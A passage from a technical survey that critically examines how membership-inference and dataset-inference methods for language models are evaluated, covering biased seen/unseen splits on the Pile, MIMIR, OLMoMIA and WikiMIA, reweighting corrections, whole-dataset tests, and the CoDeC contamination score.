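Seen and unseen text can still differ when their dates are close. When Duan and colleagues used newer Wikipedia articles as unseen text, the reference detector's AUC rose to 0.796. Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.799 on the same comparison using only the text. They also compared ArXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's paper template, but the effect on the score was small. At a 1% false-positive rate, the text-only method caught 2.7%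 of the seen papers and the best detector caught 2.5%.

The most instructive failure is a dataset of old books that Meeus and other colleagues built in an earlier study from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The seen and unseen books were all first published between 1850 and 1910, and were separated only by when the library added them to its site. Between those additions, the library changed the standard text at the front of each file, including the ending of a web link from .htm to .html. Das and colleagues used only the first 1,000 characters of each book and caught 55.1% of the seen books at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best detector. They still caught 16.6% without the standard text. When Meeus and colleagues re-examined their dataset with the first and last tenth of each book removed, their text-only AUC was still 0.89, helped by old spellings such as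 "mediæval".

### Filters that spoil a held-out split

Both groups therefore recommend a random held-out split, such as the Pile's. Meeus and colleagues checked the Pile's split with the same word-count classifier, first as published and then on two versions of MIMIR. The lenient version has the original limit of 80% known 13-grams, and the strict, low-overlap version has a limit of 20% known 7-grams. The last column repeats the loss AUCs of the 12-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia on the strict version for comparison.

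| Subset | Text only, no filter | Text only, lenient | Text only, strict | Loss, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.666 |
| Pile-CC | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.574 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 | 0.780 |
| ArXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

Without a filter, the classifier is close to chance everywhere. The lenient filter changes little except on GitHub, where the text-only AUC is 0.679, almost the same as the loss AUC of 0.678. This strongly supports Duan and colleagues' suspicion about their filter.

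The strict filter distorts the comparison much more. On PubMed Central, a classifier using only word counts reaches an AUC of 0.783, so the rise in the loss AUC to 0.780 may not reflect training at all. On ArXiv and Wikipedia, the loss AUC is 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the classifier's. That gap may reflect training or differences between the texts that word counts do not capture.

Detectors that score well on the strict version need the same scrutiny. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAMIA, which examines how the loss changes from one token to the next. It measures, among other things, how fast the loss falls over a passage, how much it fluctuates, and how far it drops when the passage is repeated. It then combines these measurements, in one version using a classifier trained on texts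 known to be seen or unseen. On the strict GitHub split, CAMIA reached an AUC of 0.92 with the largest deduplicated Pythia model.

Chang and colleagues report a text-only classifier alongside their detectors. They used a version of MIMIR with an intermediate filter, which removes unseen texts with more than 20% of their 13-grams in the training data. On GitHub, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.79, the loss score 0.81 and CAMIA 0.85. A classifier that doesn't use the model therefore nearly matched the loss score there.

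CAMIA looks much better than the text-only classifier at low false-positive rates. At a 1% rate, CAMIA caught about 60% of the seen GitHub files, while the classifier caught none. The classifier therefore did worse than random guessing, which would have caught 1%, despite its AUC of 0.79. It probably gave its highest score to more than 1% of the unseen files as well, so no threshold could catch seen files and stay within the 1% limit. Das and colleagues wrote a separate method for low false-positive rates, which searches for words and phrases that occur in many seen texts and hardly any unseen ones, and it would be a fairer baseline for CAMIA.

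Chang and colleagues also report the average loss on seen and unseen text for several model sizes. On strictly filtered GitHub files, the 160-million-parameter Pythia has an average loss of 1.41 on seen files and 2.49 on unseen ones, while the 12-billion-parameter model has losses of 0.71 and 1.72. The gap is about 1 in both cases, although the larger model has 75 times as many parameters and should retain more of its training data. One would expect a constant gap if the unseen files were simply more unusual. On Pile-CC, where text-only classifiers do little better than chance, the gap grows from 0.07 for the smaller model to 0.15 for the larger one, which looks more like an effect of training, though a tiny one. With the lenient filter, CAMIA's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.53 on the five subsets that Chang and colleagues tested, which did not include GitHub.

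### Two copies of a rare document

Removing duplicates can introduce a bias, even though it is meant to make the labels cleaner. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two rare documents that are near-copies of each other. Suppose a coin toss assigns each document to the training set or the held-out set. The developers then remove duplicates from the training set, and the researchers remove every held-out document that matches something in the training set, but nobody compares the held-out documents with one another.

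| First copy | Second copy | Copies left in seen set | Copies left in unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | training | 1 | 0 |
| training | held-out | 1 | 0 |
| held-out | training | 1 | 0 |
| held-out | held-out | 0 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the pair contributes 0.75 documents to the seen set on average and 0.5 to the unseen set. A document without a copy contributes 0.5 to each. Text that tends to have copies, such as licences, standard functions and reposted articles, is therefore more common in the seen set. A classifier can learn this difference from the text alone.

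The imbalance is far greater when the held-out set is small. If it receives one document in 1,000, as each of the Pile's held-out sets does, a document without a copy has a 0.001 chance of landing there. Copies in the pair survive there only if both land there, so the average number of surviving copies is 0.000002. Copied text becomes about 500 times rarer in the unseen set than it should be, while its share of the seen set barely changes. Real filters compare n-grams rather than whole documents, but they skew the two sets in the same direction.

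Wang and colleagues point out that the correct order is to deduplicate the whole corpus and then split it at random. Only the developers can do this, and they have to do it before training. The deduplicated Pile wasn't made this way, because EleutherAI deduplicated only the training data. It therefore differs from the untouched test split even if researchers add no filter of their own.

### Why a failed classifier is not enough

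Meeus and colleagues warn against relying on repeated adjustment of the two sets until a text-only classifier can no longer separate them. The classifier's AUC is a lower bound on how different the texts are, so a result near 0.5 shows only that this classifier, with these features, could not separate them. Their classifier ignored word order and every word that appeared in fewer than 5% of the documents.

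LAION-MI, a benchmark for image generators trained on captioned images, shows how the approach can go wrong. Its makers translated foreign captions into English to serve as unseen examples, trained a classifier to tell them from the seen captions, and kept a subset that the classifier had trouble separating. A plot of the two groups showed a close match. Das and colleagues then found that a few of the original captions contained Cyrillic letters or a special kind of blank space, which the translation program almost never produced. By searching for short strings like these, they identified 8.9% of the seen captions at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best detector. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate depends on unusual examples, which can differ between two groups that match on average.

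It is safer to use a split whose member and non-member texts match by construction, and to use the text-only classifier to check for mistakes.

### Text before and after a checkpoint

Training text from before and after a checkpoint can form the two groups for comparison, as long as both come from the same pass through shuffled data. Both groups have gone through the same collection, filtering and deduplication. The texts compared are fixed-length sequences, because developers cut and join documents into these before training.

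Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* to build OLMoMIA, a benchmark for the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Its seen texts come from the first 100,000 training steps and its unseen texts from steps 400,000 to 500,000. They tested detectors on the checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 steps and averaged the results.

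They then deliberately varied how much the seen and unseen texts differed in topic. They used a separate model to represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, and sorted the seen and unseen texts into 50 clusters each. The Easy set pairs the seen and unseen clusters that are furthest apart, the Medium set uses a pair at the median distance, and the Hard set uses the closest pair. They chose the Random set without using the clusters. Each set has 500 seen and 500 unseen texts and comes in two versions, one with texts of up to 64 tokens and one with texts of up to 128.

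The detector they were proposing, EM-MIA, builds on an older one called ReCaLL. ReCaLL places another text in front of the passage and measures how much this changes the passage's log-probability:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | prefix) / LL(x)

where LL is the average log-probability per token. It works best when the prefix is a text that the model has not seen, which is awkward for someone who doesn't know which texts those are. EM-MIA starts from rough guesses by Min-K%++. It tries every text in the test set as a prefix for all the others, relabels the texts that make good prefixes as probably unseen, and repeats the process ten times.

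| OLMoMIA set | Loss, 64 tokens | Loss, 128 tokens | EM-MIA, 64 tokens | EM-MIA, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.509 |
| Hard | 0.433 | 0.515 | 0.472 | 0.502 |
| Medium | 0.589 | 0.490 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Easy | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.998 | 0.974 |

All four sets use the same checkpoints and ranges of training steps. They differ only in their topics, and that difference moves EM-MIA from chance to near-perfect scores. This is more naturally read as EM-MIA sorting texts by topic than as strong performance across a wide range of conditions, which is how Kim and colleagues present it. EM-MIA is well suited to sorting by topic because it compares every text in the set with every other. It also scored above 0.96 on WikiMIA, where date and topic separate the groups. The loss column shows that the bias can be arbitrary. On the Easy set, loss ranks the 64-token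 texts the wrong way round and the 128-token texts the right way, presumably because one topic happened to be harder to predict than the other.

OLMoMIA's labels are flawed too. OLMo 7B finished its first pass through the data after about 452,000 steps, then continued on a reshuffled copy of the same corpus. If Kim and colleagues drew their unseen texts evenly from steps 400,000 to 500,000, nearly half came from the second pass, and the model had already read most of those by the 400,000-step checkpoint. Roughly four in ten of the "unseen" texts would then be mislabelled at that checkpoint. Such errors pull the AUC towards 0.5, so the result on the Random set is weaker evidence against the detectors than it looks. Kim and colleagues did not run a text-only classifier on their sets either.

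Wang and colleagues addressed both problems in CheckMIABench by stopping the unseen range at the end of the first pass and running text-only classifiers before testing any detector. For Pythia, they used the deduplicated models at step 97,000, which leaves about 1,500 steps of unseen text. They represented the texts as plain word counts, as counts that give rare words more weight, and as numerical summaries from two neural networks, Word2Vec and BERT. For each of these four representations, they trained three kinds of classifier and reported the best of the three, which should make any difference easier to find.

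| | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | step 97,000 | step 400,000 |
| Seen text from steps | 0 to 97,000 | 0 to 400,000 |
| Unseen text from steps | 97,000 to 98,500 | 401,000 to 452,000 |
| Text-only AUC | 0.490 to 0.505 | 0.491 to 0.496 |
| Loss | 0.506 to 0.513 | 0.505 |
| zlib ratio | 0.499 to 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.489 to 0.502 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489 to 0.499 | 0.490 |
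| ReCaLL | 0.487 to 0.498 | 0.521 |
| MoPe | 0.487 to 0.504 | not tested |

Neither the text-only classifiers nor the detectors distinguished seen texts from unseen ones better than chance. Every AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so even ReCaLL's 0.521 on OLMo is well within the range of chance. On Pythia, the scores do not rise with model size. Only one result stands out. MoPe, which adds noise to a model's weights, caught 2.5% of the seen texts at a 1% false-positive rate on the 70-million-parameter model. But that threshold depends on only about ten of the 1,000 unseen texts. Luck alone would produce a figure this high slightly less than once in 100 tests, and Wang and colleagues ran 30 such tests on Pythia. On the largest of the five models, MoPe caught only 0.6%.

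These results agree with MIMIR's but cannot rule out a weak signal. An experiment of this size would usually miss a true AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also did not test the reference detector, which was the only one in MIMIR with a consistent advantage outside GitHub, or the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, where that advantage was largest. The seen texts are spread over the whole training run up to the checkpoint. On Pythia, the average one entered training about 48,500 steps before the checkpoint, so later training could have weakened its effect on the model.

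A split by training step has limited uses. It requires the training data, the exact order in which it was used, and a checkpoint saved partway through training. Wang and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama and Qwen do not provide all of this. The split also tests an unfinished model on random pieces of its corpus. Most of those pieces look nothing like a benchmark question, and a question copied onto many web pages will tend to appear both before and after the checkpoint. Parts of a long document may also fall on both sides, because the shuffle can separate sequences cut from the same book.

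Das and colleagues suggest the DataComp-LM project as another source of matching text for newer models. Researchers in that project trained models on random samples from a huge pool of web text, so the rest of the pool can supply the unseen examples. The models trained only on the part of their sample that passed a quality filter, so the unseen text has to pass the same filter. *OLMO-DETECT*, a later benchmark for OLMo 2, instead matches seen and unseen texts to each other.

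### Reweighting the unseen text

Sometimes the only unseen text available is known to differ from the seen text. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) use a method from medical research for cases where treatments can't be assigned at random. Patients who take a drug may be younger than those who don't, for example, so researchers give more weight to the untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues define the treatment as inclusion in the training data and the outcome as the detector's score.

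The weights come from a text-only classifier. For each text x it estimates the propensity score π(x), which is the probability that a text with this content belongs to the seen group. Each unseen text then receives the weight π(x) / (1 − π(x)). The estimated effect of training on the score is

effect = (1/n) × [ Σ score(x) over seen texts − Σ score(x) × π(x) / (1 − π(x)) over unseen texts ]

where n is the number of seen texts.

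Suppose the model's average loss is 1.0 on ordinary GitHub code and 3.0 on unusual GitHub files, whether or not it trained on them. Also suppose a filter has removed most of the ordinary code from the unseen group.

| | Seen files | Unseen files | π | Weight | Unseen files after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 3 | 90 |
| Unusual files | 10 | 70 | 0.125 | 1/7 | 10 |

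After weighting, the average loss is 1.2 on both the seen and unseen files, so the estimated effect of training is zero. Without weighting, the averages are 1.2 on the seen files and 2.4 on the unseen ones, a gap that could be mistaken for strong evidence of memorization. The same weights can correct an AUC by making some comparisons between seen and unseen texts count more than others.

Even and colleagues applied the correction to the perplexity scores of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on six MIMIR subsets. It removed most of the apparent signal on ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, where the texts differ most, but changed the scores only modestly on Hacker News, Wikipedia and Pile-CC. This pattern fits the text-only results of Meeus and colleagues, which is unsurprising because Even and colleagues estimated the propensity scores with a similar word-count classifier.

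They also tested the method in cases where they could check its result. They took the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, fine-tuned the smallest Pythia on a random half of them, and used the other half as matching unseen text. The loss AUC was about 0.6. With titles from the second Trump administration as the unseen text, it rose above 0.95, and the correction brought it back to about 0.6. In a simulation with a simple statistical model, the true AUC was 0.561, and a mismatch between the groups raised it to 0.669. The correction gave 0.562 with the exact propensity scores, but 0.595 with scores that an imperfect classifier estimated from the data, which left almost a third of the bias in place.

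The correction cannot adjust for a difference that its classifier doesn't detect, a limit it shares with any text-only check. It also needs the two groups to overlap, meaning that every kind of text in the seen group must have had some chance of appearing in the unseen group. The error grows as that chance approaches zero, and small samples make it worse. The GitHub set has only 268 unseen texts. After Even and colleagues balanced the groups and set aside 80% of the texts to train the classifier, each test used about 54 seen and 54 unseen files. They capped the propensity scores at 0.99, which still allows a single file to count 99 times. WikiMIA is close to the worst case because its two groups are so easy to tell apart. Hardly any of the later pages resemble the earlier ones, and the corrected score would depend on the few that do.

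## Testing whole datasets: LLM Dataset Inference on subsets of the Pile

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined weak scores for individual passages into one test for a whole dataset, such as a benchmark or a writer's collected articles. The test detected training text from all 20 Pile subsets it was tried on. It also needs a similar set of texts that the model has not seen, which the Pile provides but which is missing in most real disputes.

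### How weak scores add up

In the earlier example, the gap between seen and unseen texts was a tenth of a standard deviation, which gave a passage-level AUC of about 0.53. A t-test divides this gap by its standard error and converts the result into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the direction that training would produce.

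| Texts per side | Standard error | t | One-sided p | Chance that p falls below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 500 | 0.063 | 1.58 | 0.057 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 83% |

Each p-value is for an observed difference of exactly 0.1. In real samples the difference varies around that value, so the last column gives the test's power, which is how often it would detect the difference at a p-value threshold of 0.1.

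The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. A thousand extracts from ten books carry much less information than one extract from each of a thousand books.

### The procedure step by step

Maini and colleagues had copyright disputes in mind, with a neutral arbiter who can obtain the model's token probabilities but not its weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. The author supplies a suspect set, which the model may have trained on, and a validation set, which it has not. The arbiter splits each set at random into halves A and B.
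2. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every text. They include the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and comparisons with four reference models. Others measure how the model's predictions change after small edits such as synonyms, typos or deleted words. Many of the 52 overlap heavily.
3. On the A halves, a linear regression learns a weight for each score, with suspect texts labelled 0 and validation texts labelled 1. Before this, the arbiter puts the scores on a common scale and replaces the most extreme 2.5% at each end with the average.
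4. On the B halves, the arbiter uses these weights to combine the scores into one number per text and drops the extremes again. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the validation texts.

As with a text-only classifier, the final test has to use texts that the regression did not learn from.

Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the p-values:

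p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined value is never lower than the largest of the ten p-values. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, while ten of 0.07 combine to 0.52. Detections are therefore stronger evidence than the lenient threshold suggests. For the same reason, a high combined p-value on unseen text is easy to obtain.

### Results on Pythia

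Maini and colleagues compared the training and validation splits of each Pile subset on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. With 1,000 texts, the largest model's p-values were below 0.1 on every subset, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower.

Such small p-values are surprising. With 1,000 texts per side, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires a gap of about half a standard deviation, or a passage-level AUC of about 0.64. In MIMIR, the best detector came close to that on Wikipedia with the original 12-billion-parameter model, but was well below it on most subsets. Combining many scores may explain the improvement. The regression may also be using differences between the two splits that are unrelated to training, since it is fitted to separate them using any difference the scores reflect. Maini and colleagues don't report a text-only classifier, which could help to decide between these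 explanations.

To check for false positives, Maini and colleagues divided each subset's validation text into two groups of 500 and treated one as the suspect set. All the p-values were above 0.5, so the test did not flag random halves of the same unseen text. This check used no text from the training split, so it cannot reveal a difference between the training and validation splits. It also used half as many texts as the main experiment. Some other ways of handling outliers did produce false positives on these subsets, and Maini and colleagues chose the final method after comparing them, so the lack of false positives is partly a result of selection.

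More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 texts to reach significance, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. The few difficult subsets that needed the most texts also benefited most from a larger model. In tests limited to 500 texts, p-values were generally lower for models trained on the original Pile than for those trained on the deduplicated copy, which fits the earlier evidence that repetition makes text easier to detect.

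Individual scores performed inconsistently across subsets. Replacing words with synonyms worked well on PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, but gave an AUC below 0.5 on PubMed Abstracts. Min-K% had an AUC near 0.5 on Wikipedia and near 0.4 on ArXiv and OpenWebText2, a set of web pages. The learned weights also varied, with scores based on edited text mattering for Pile-CC and perplexity for OpenWebText2.

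Maini and colleagues take this as a reason to learn new weights for each dataset. But an AUC of 0.4, like the loss score's 0.463 on OLMo's Reddit text, suggests small samples or a difference between the texts being compared. If the texts differ, learning new weights makes the detector rely partly on that difference.

### From sentences to collections

A p-value for one dataset doesn't show how often the method would be right across many datasets. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) adapted the procedure to measure AUC at four scales: sentences of 43 tokens on average, paragraphs of up to 2,048 tokens, whole documents, and collections of up to 500 documents. The paper used ten scores, all based on perplexity, zlib or Min-K%, and learned their weights from 1,000 texts known to be seen and 1,000 known to be unseen.

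These are their AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The last column includes the standard deviation over five runs.

| Subset | Sentence | Paragraph | Document | Collection of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 ± 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |
| Hacker News | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.499 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.615 ± 0.089 |
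| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 0.505 | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.551 ± 0.126 |

Detection began to work on individual documents for ArXiv, whose papers are long, but otherwise only on large collections. Even on ArXiv, collections of a few dozen documents scored barely above chance. Puerto and colleagues conclude that aggregation helps once the paragraph-level AUC exceeds about 0.51. On GitHub, the paragraph-level AUC was 0.494, and collections of 500 files reached only 0.497. Model size also affected detection, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reached 0.718 on ArXiv collections.

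The first three rows are close to what simple averaging predicts. If 500 independent texts had the paragraph-level AUCs in the table and normally distributed scores, the collections would have AUCs of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.73. Each document therefore seems to have contributed about as much information as one paragraph.

Sampling from small pools of papers explains the large standard deviations. The Pile's held-out data contains only about 4,800 ArXiv papers, too few for many separate collections of 500, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the seen papers and 1,000 from the unseen ones. Suppose each pool had 3,800 papers, with one score per paper, and training had no effect on the scores. The averages of the two pools would still typically differ by about 0.023 standard deviations, and the collections drawn from them would differ by the same amount on average. This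 alone would typically move the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.36 or 0.64. The ArXiv result is far outside that range, but the results for OpenWebText2 and FreeLaw are not.

Puerto and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia further, for four passes over the Pile's Wikipedia validation split, and used the Wikipedia test split as unseen text. Neither split was in the original training data. The AUC was 0.577 for paragraphs and 0.997 for collections of 500 articles. With this much training, collections of 100 articles were enough for an AUC above 0.9.

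### The validation set must match

Every result so far depends on the validation set being unseen by the model and distributed like the suspect set. If the sets differ in some way besides whether the model saw them in training, a low p-value shows only that they differ.

Maini and colleagues demonstrated the danger using WikiMIA. They replaced its older pages, which Pythia may have trained on, with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split, which Pythia had not trained on. Min-K% still separated this text from the newer pages with an AUC of about 0.7, although neither group was in the training data.

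LLM Dataset Inference suggests that authors could use unpublished drafts as validation text. However, an editor has usually polished the published version, so it may be easier for a model to predict than a rejected draft, even if the model trained on neither. The drafts must also have stayed private.

LLM Dataset Inference can give false positives even when it compares random subsets of one person's writing. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia on 450. They then ran the test on two groups of the remaining posts, which the model had not trained on. All five tests gave false positives, with a p-value of 0.002 for five extracts per post and below 0.001 for 10 to 25.

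Zhao and colleagues blame differences in topic between posts. The t-test makes this worse by treating extracts from the same post as independent. If the scores of extracts from the same post have a correlation of 0.1, taking 25 extracts from each post makes the variance of the average score 3.4 times what the test assumes. An arbiter should treat each post as one observation and keep all its extracts in the same half of the data.

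### Generating the missing validation text

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, replaces the missing validation set with generated text:

1. Cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two groups.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Llama 3 8B, on the first group so that it learns to imitate the documents.
3. Split each snippet in the second group into a beginning and an ending, and have the fine-tuned model write a new ending. The original endings become the suspect set, and the generated ones become the validation set.
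4. Train a text-only classifier to tell original endings from generated ones. Train a second, combined classifier that also receives membership scores from the model under investigation.
5. On new pairs of endings, test whether the combined classifier separates the two kinds better than the text-only classifier does.

Suppose the text-only classifier assigns a 0.52 probability of being generated to a generated ending and 0.48 to the original, a gap of 0.04. If the combined classifier assigns them 0.56 and 0.46, its gap is 0.10, and the pair contributes the difference between the gaps, 0.06. A t-test checks whether the average contribution over 1,000 pairs is above zero.

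The generated text has to be very close to the original. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase passages, a classifier detected the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly from words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". Endings generated with their own method lowered the AUC to 0.52. Calibration was still necessary because the ordinary t-test gave p-values below 0.001 for both seen and unseen text.

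Generated text also tends to be simpler, which lowers its loss and can hide the effect of training. A regression with unrestricted weights could reverse the sign of a score to fit this difference, so Zhao and colleagues allowed only positive weights.

They tested the method on 16 Pile subsets with the deduplicated 1-billion-parameter Pythia, using a threshold of 0.05. Ten of the subsets are below:

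| Subset | Seen: text-only AUC | Seen: combined AUC | Seen: p | Unseen: text-only AUC | Unseen: combined AUC | Unseen: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 0.556 | 0.582 | 0.002 | 0.553 | 0.533 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.524 | 1.00 |
| ArXiv | 0.536 | 0.591 | <0.001 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.74 |
| PubMed Central | 0.546 | 0.581 | <0.001 | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.11 |
| Hacker News | 0.567 | 0.607 | <0.001 | 0.580 | 0.567 | 0.43 |
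| DM Mathematics | 0.539 | 0.555 | 0.002 | 0.540 | 0.513 | 1.00 |
| FreeLaw | 0.528 | 0.584 | <0.001 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.09 |
| GitHub | 0.536 | 0.557 | 0.003 | 0.539 | 0.554 | 0.07 |
| EuroParl (parliamentary debates) | 0.510 | 0.570 | <0.001 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.07 |
| StackExchange | 0.543 | 0.601 | <0.001 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.06 |

All 16 seen sets had p-values below the threshold and all 16 unseen sets had p-values above it, though some only narrowly. Zhao and colleagues write that every unseen p-value was above 0.1, but the last four in their table are between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four sets, a quarter of the unseen ones, would have been false positives at the 0.1 threshold used in LLM Dataset Inference.

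Those four subsets also weaken the argument behind the method. Zhao and colleagues reason that any advantage of the combined classifier must come from the language model's training on the suspect text. Yet adding the membership scores raised the AUC by 0.025 on unseen EuroParl and FreeLaw text. A billion-parameter language model can probably recognize awkward generated text that a small classifier misses, whether or not it trained on the original. On GitHub, the improvement was 0.021 for seen text and 0.015 for unseen text, too small a difference to separate the two clearly.

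The method also gave the right answers on the blog posts, with p-values of 0.01 for seen posts and 0.13 for unseen ones. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, Zhao and colleagues took seen text from Dolma and unseen text from Paloma, an evaluation collection. The p-values for seen and unseen text were 0.009 and 1.0 on Wikipedia, and 0.01 and 0.68 on Common Crawl. The OLMo results are encouraging, but they come from only four tests.

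Zhao and colleagues removed a different share of outliers for each Pythia size, from 1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model to 20% for the 410-million-parameter one, and an arbiter testing an unfamiliar model would not know which share to remove. The generator also needs a lot of text. For Pile-CC it had 3,000 documents with up to 30 snippets each, far more than many benchmarks contain. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) limited the method to 2,000 texts per set, and it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 tests.

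### How much contamination an audit can find

These experiments use datasets that the model saw either in full or not at all, but a model may have trained on only some of a benchmark's questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) worked out how large that share must be before an audit is likely to detect it.

Let α be the share of questions that the model has seen, and let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. Contamination then moves the benchmark's average by α × e. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable share is approximately

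α = 2.486 / (e × √m)

where m is the number of questions and the average for unseen text is already known precisely. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many questions. Shihab and colleagues calculated these values:

| Difference e | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | impossible | impossible | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
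| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"Impossible" means that the audit would fall short of 80% power even if the model had seen every question.

In practice, the auditor must estimate the unseen average from a validation set of n texts. The formula then replaces m with an effective sample size of 1 / (1/m + 1/n). With 1,000 questions and 1,000 validation texts, the effective sample size is 500, so a difference of 0.1 is too small to detect reliably even with full contamination. With 250 validation texts, it stays below 250 however large the benchmark is.

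Judging by MIMIR, a realistic difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to the reference detector's AUC of 0.558 on the whole Pile. With a difference of that size, an auditor would need about 15,000 questions to detect 10% contamination, or about 31,000 if they also needed an equally large validation set. Fewer should be enough if the questions were repeated many times in the training data.

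A better detector can raise e, but only up to a limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that for any given set of model outputs, the smallest detectable share cannot shrink faster than 1/√m as long as seen and unseen outputs overlap. If training leaves no trace in those outputs, contamination cannot be detected with any number of questions.

The formula also underestimates how many texts a small audit needs. Shihab and colleagues split texts from one source at random, trained small models repeatedly on one half, and checked how many texts a real test needed. In nine settings where a text-only classifier could not separate the halves, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts, and power at those sizes was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. In the eight settings where they could estimate the number needed, the formula gave a median of 59% of that number. The normal approximation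 behind the formula is probably inaccurate at such small sizes, though they did not isolate the cause.

Simulating the planned test on texts known to be seen or unseen worked better than the formula. The sizes it recommended gave power of 79% to 92% in eight settings. It produced no recommendation in the ninth, where a test at the formula's recommended size would almost always have missed the contamination. An auditor can use this simulation before running the test to decide whether a negative result would be informative, but it requires examples that the model is known to have seen, which are rarely available for a closed model.

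## CoDeC: known training subsets against datasets published later

The whole-dataset tests described so far require finding or generating unseen text that resembles the suspect dataset. CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs only the suspect dataset and the model's token probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 13 models with public training data, and it ranked datasets seen in training above unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. The NVIDIA team first posted the method in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

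The seen datasets were parts of the training corpora, and the unseen ones were mostly benchmarks, books, news and private files that the team assumed were newer than those corpora. The two groups differ in many ways besides whether a model trained on them, so it is unclear how much of the AUC comes from training.

### One extra text in front

A language model usually predicts a text better after reading a similar one, because it can pick up the format, vocabulary and style. Researchers call this in-context learning. CoDeC rests on the idea that a model gains nothing from the extra text, or even does worse, if it has already trained on the dataset. The procedure has four steps:

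1. Compute LL(x), the average log-probability per token of a text x on its own.
2. Draw another text c at random from the same dataset, put it in front of x with two line breaks in between, and compute the average for the tokens of x again. This gives LL(x | c).
3. Subtract the first from the second: Δ(x) = LL(x | c) − LL(x).
4. Repeat for every text. The CoDeC score is the share of texts with a negative Δ.

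Both averages leave out the first ten tokens of x, because the switch from one text to another disturbs them most. The ferry sentence used earlier has exactly ten tokens, so CoDeC could not score it. In the experiments, the team used one context text at a time, repeated this with five random seeds, and averaged the five values of Δ before checking the sign. They took 1,000 random texts from each dataset and cut continuous sources such as books into 600-character chunks.

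Here is the calculation for five invented texts:

| Text | LL alone | LL with context | Δ | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.60 | −2.45 | +0.15 | no |
| 2 | −1.90 | −1.97 | −0.07 | yes |
| 3 | −3.10 | −2.70 | +0.40 | no |
| 4 | −2.20 | −2.21 | −0.01 | yes |
| 5 | −2.75 | −2.68 | +0.07 | no |

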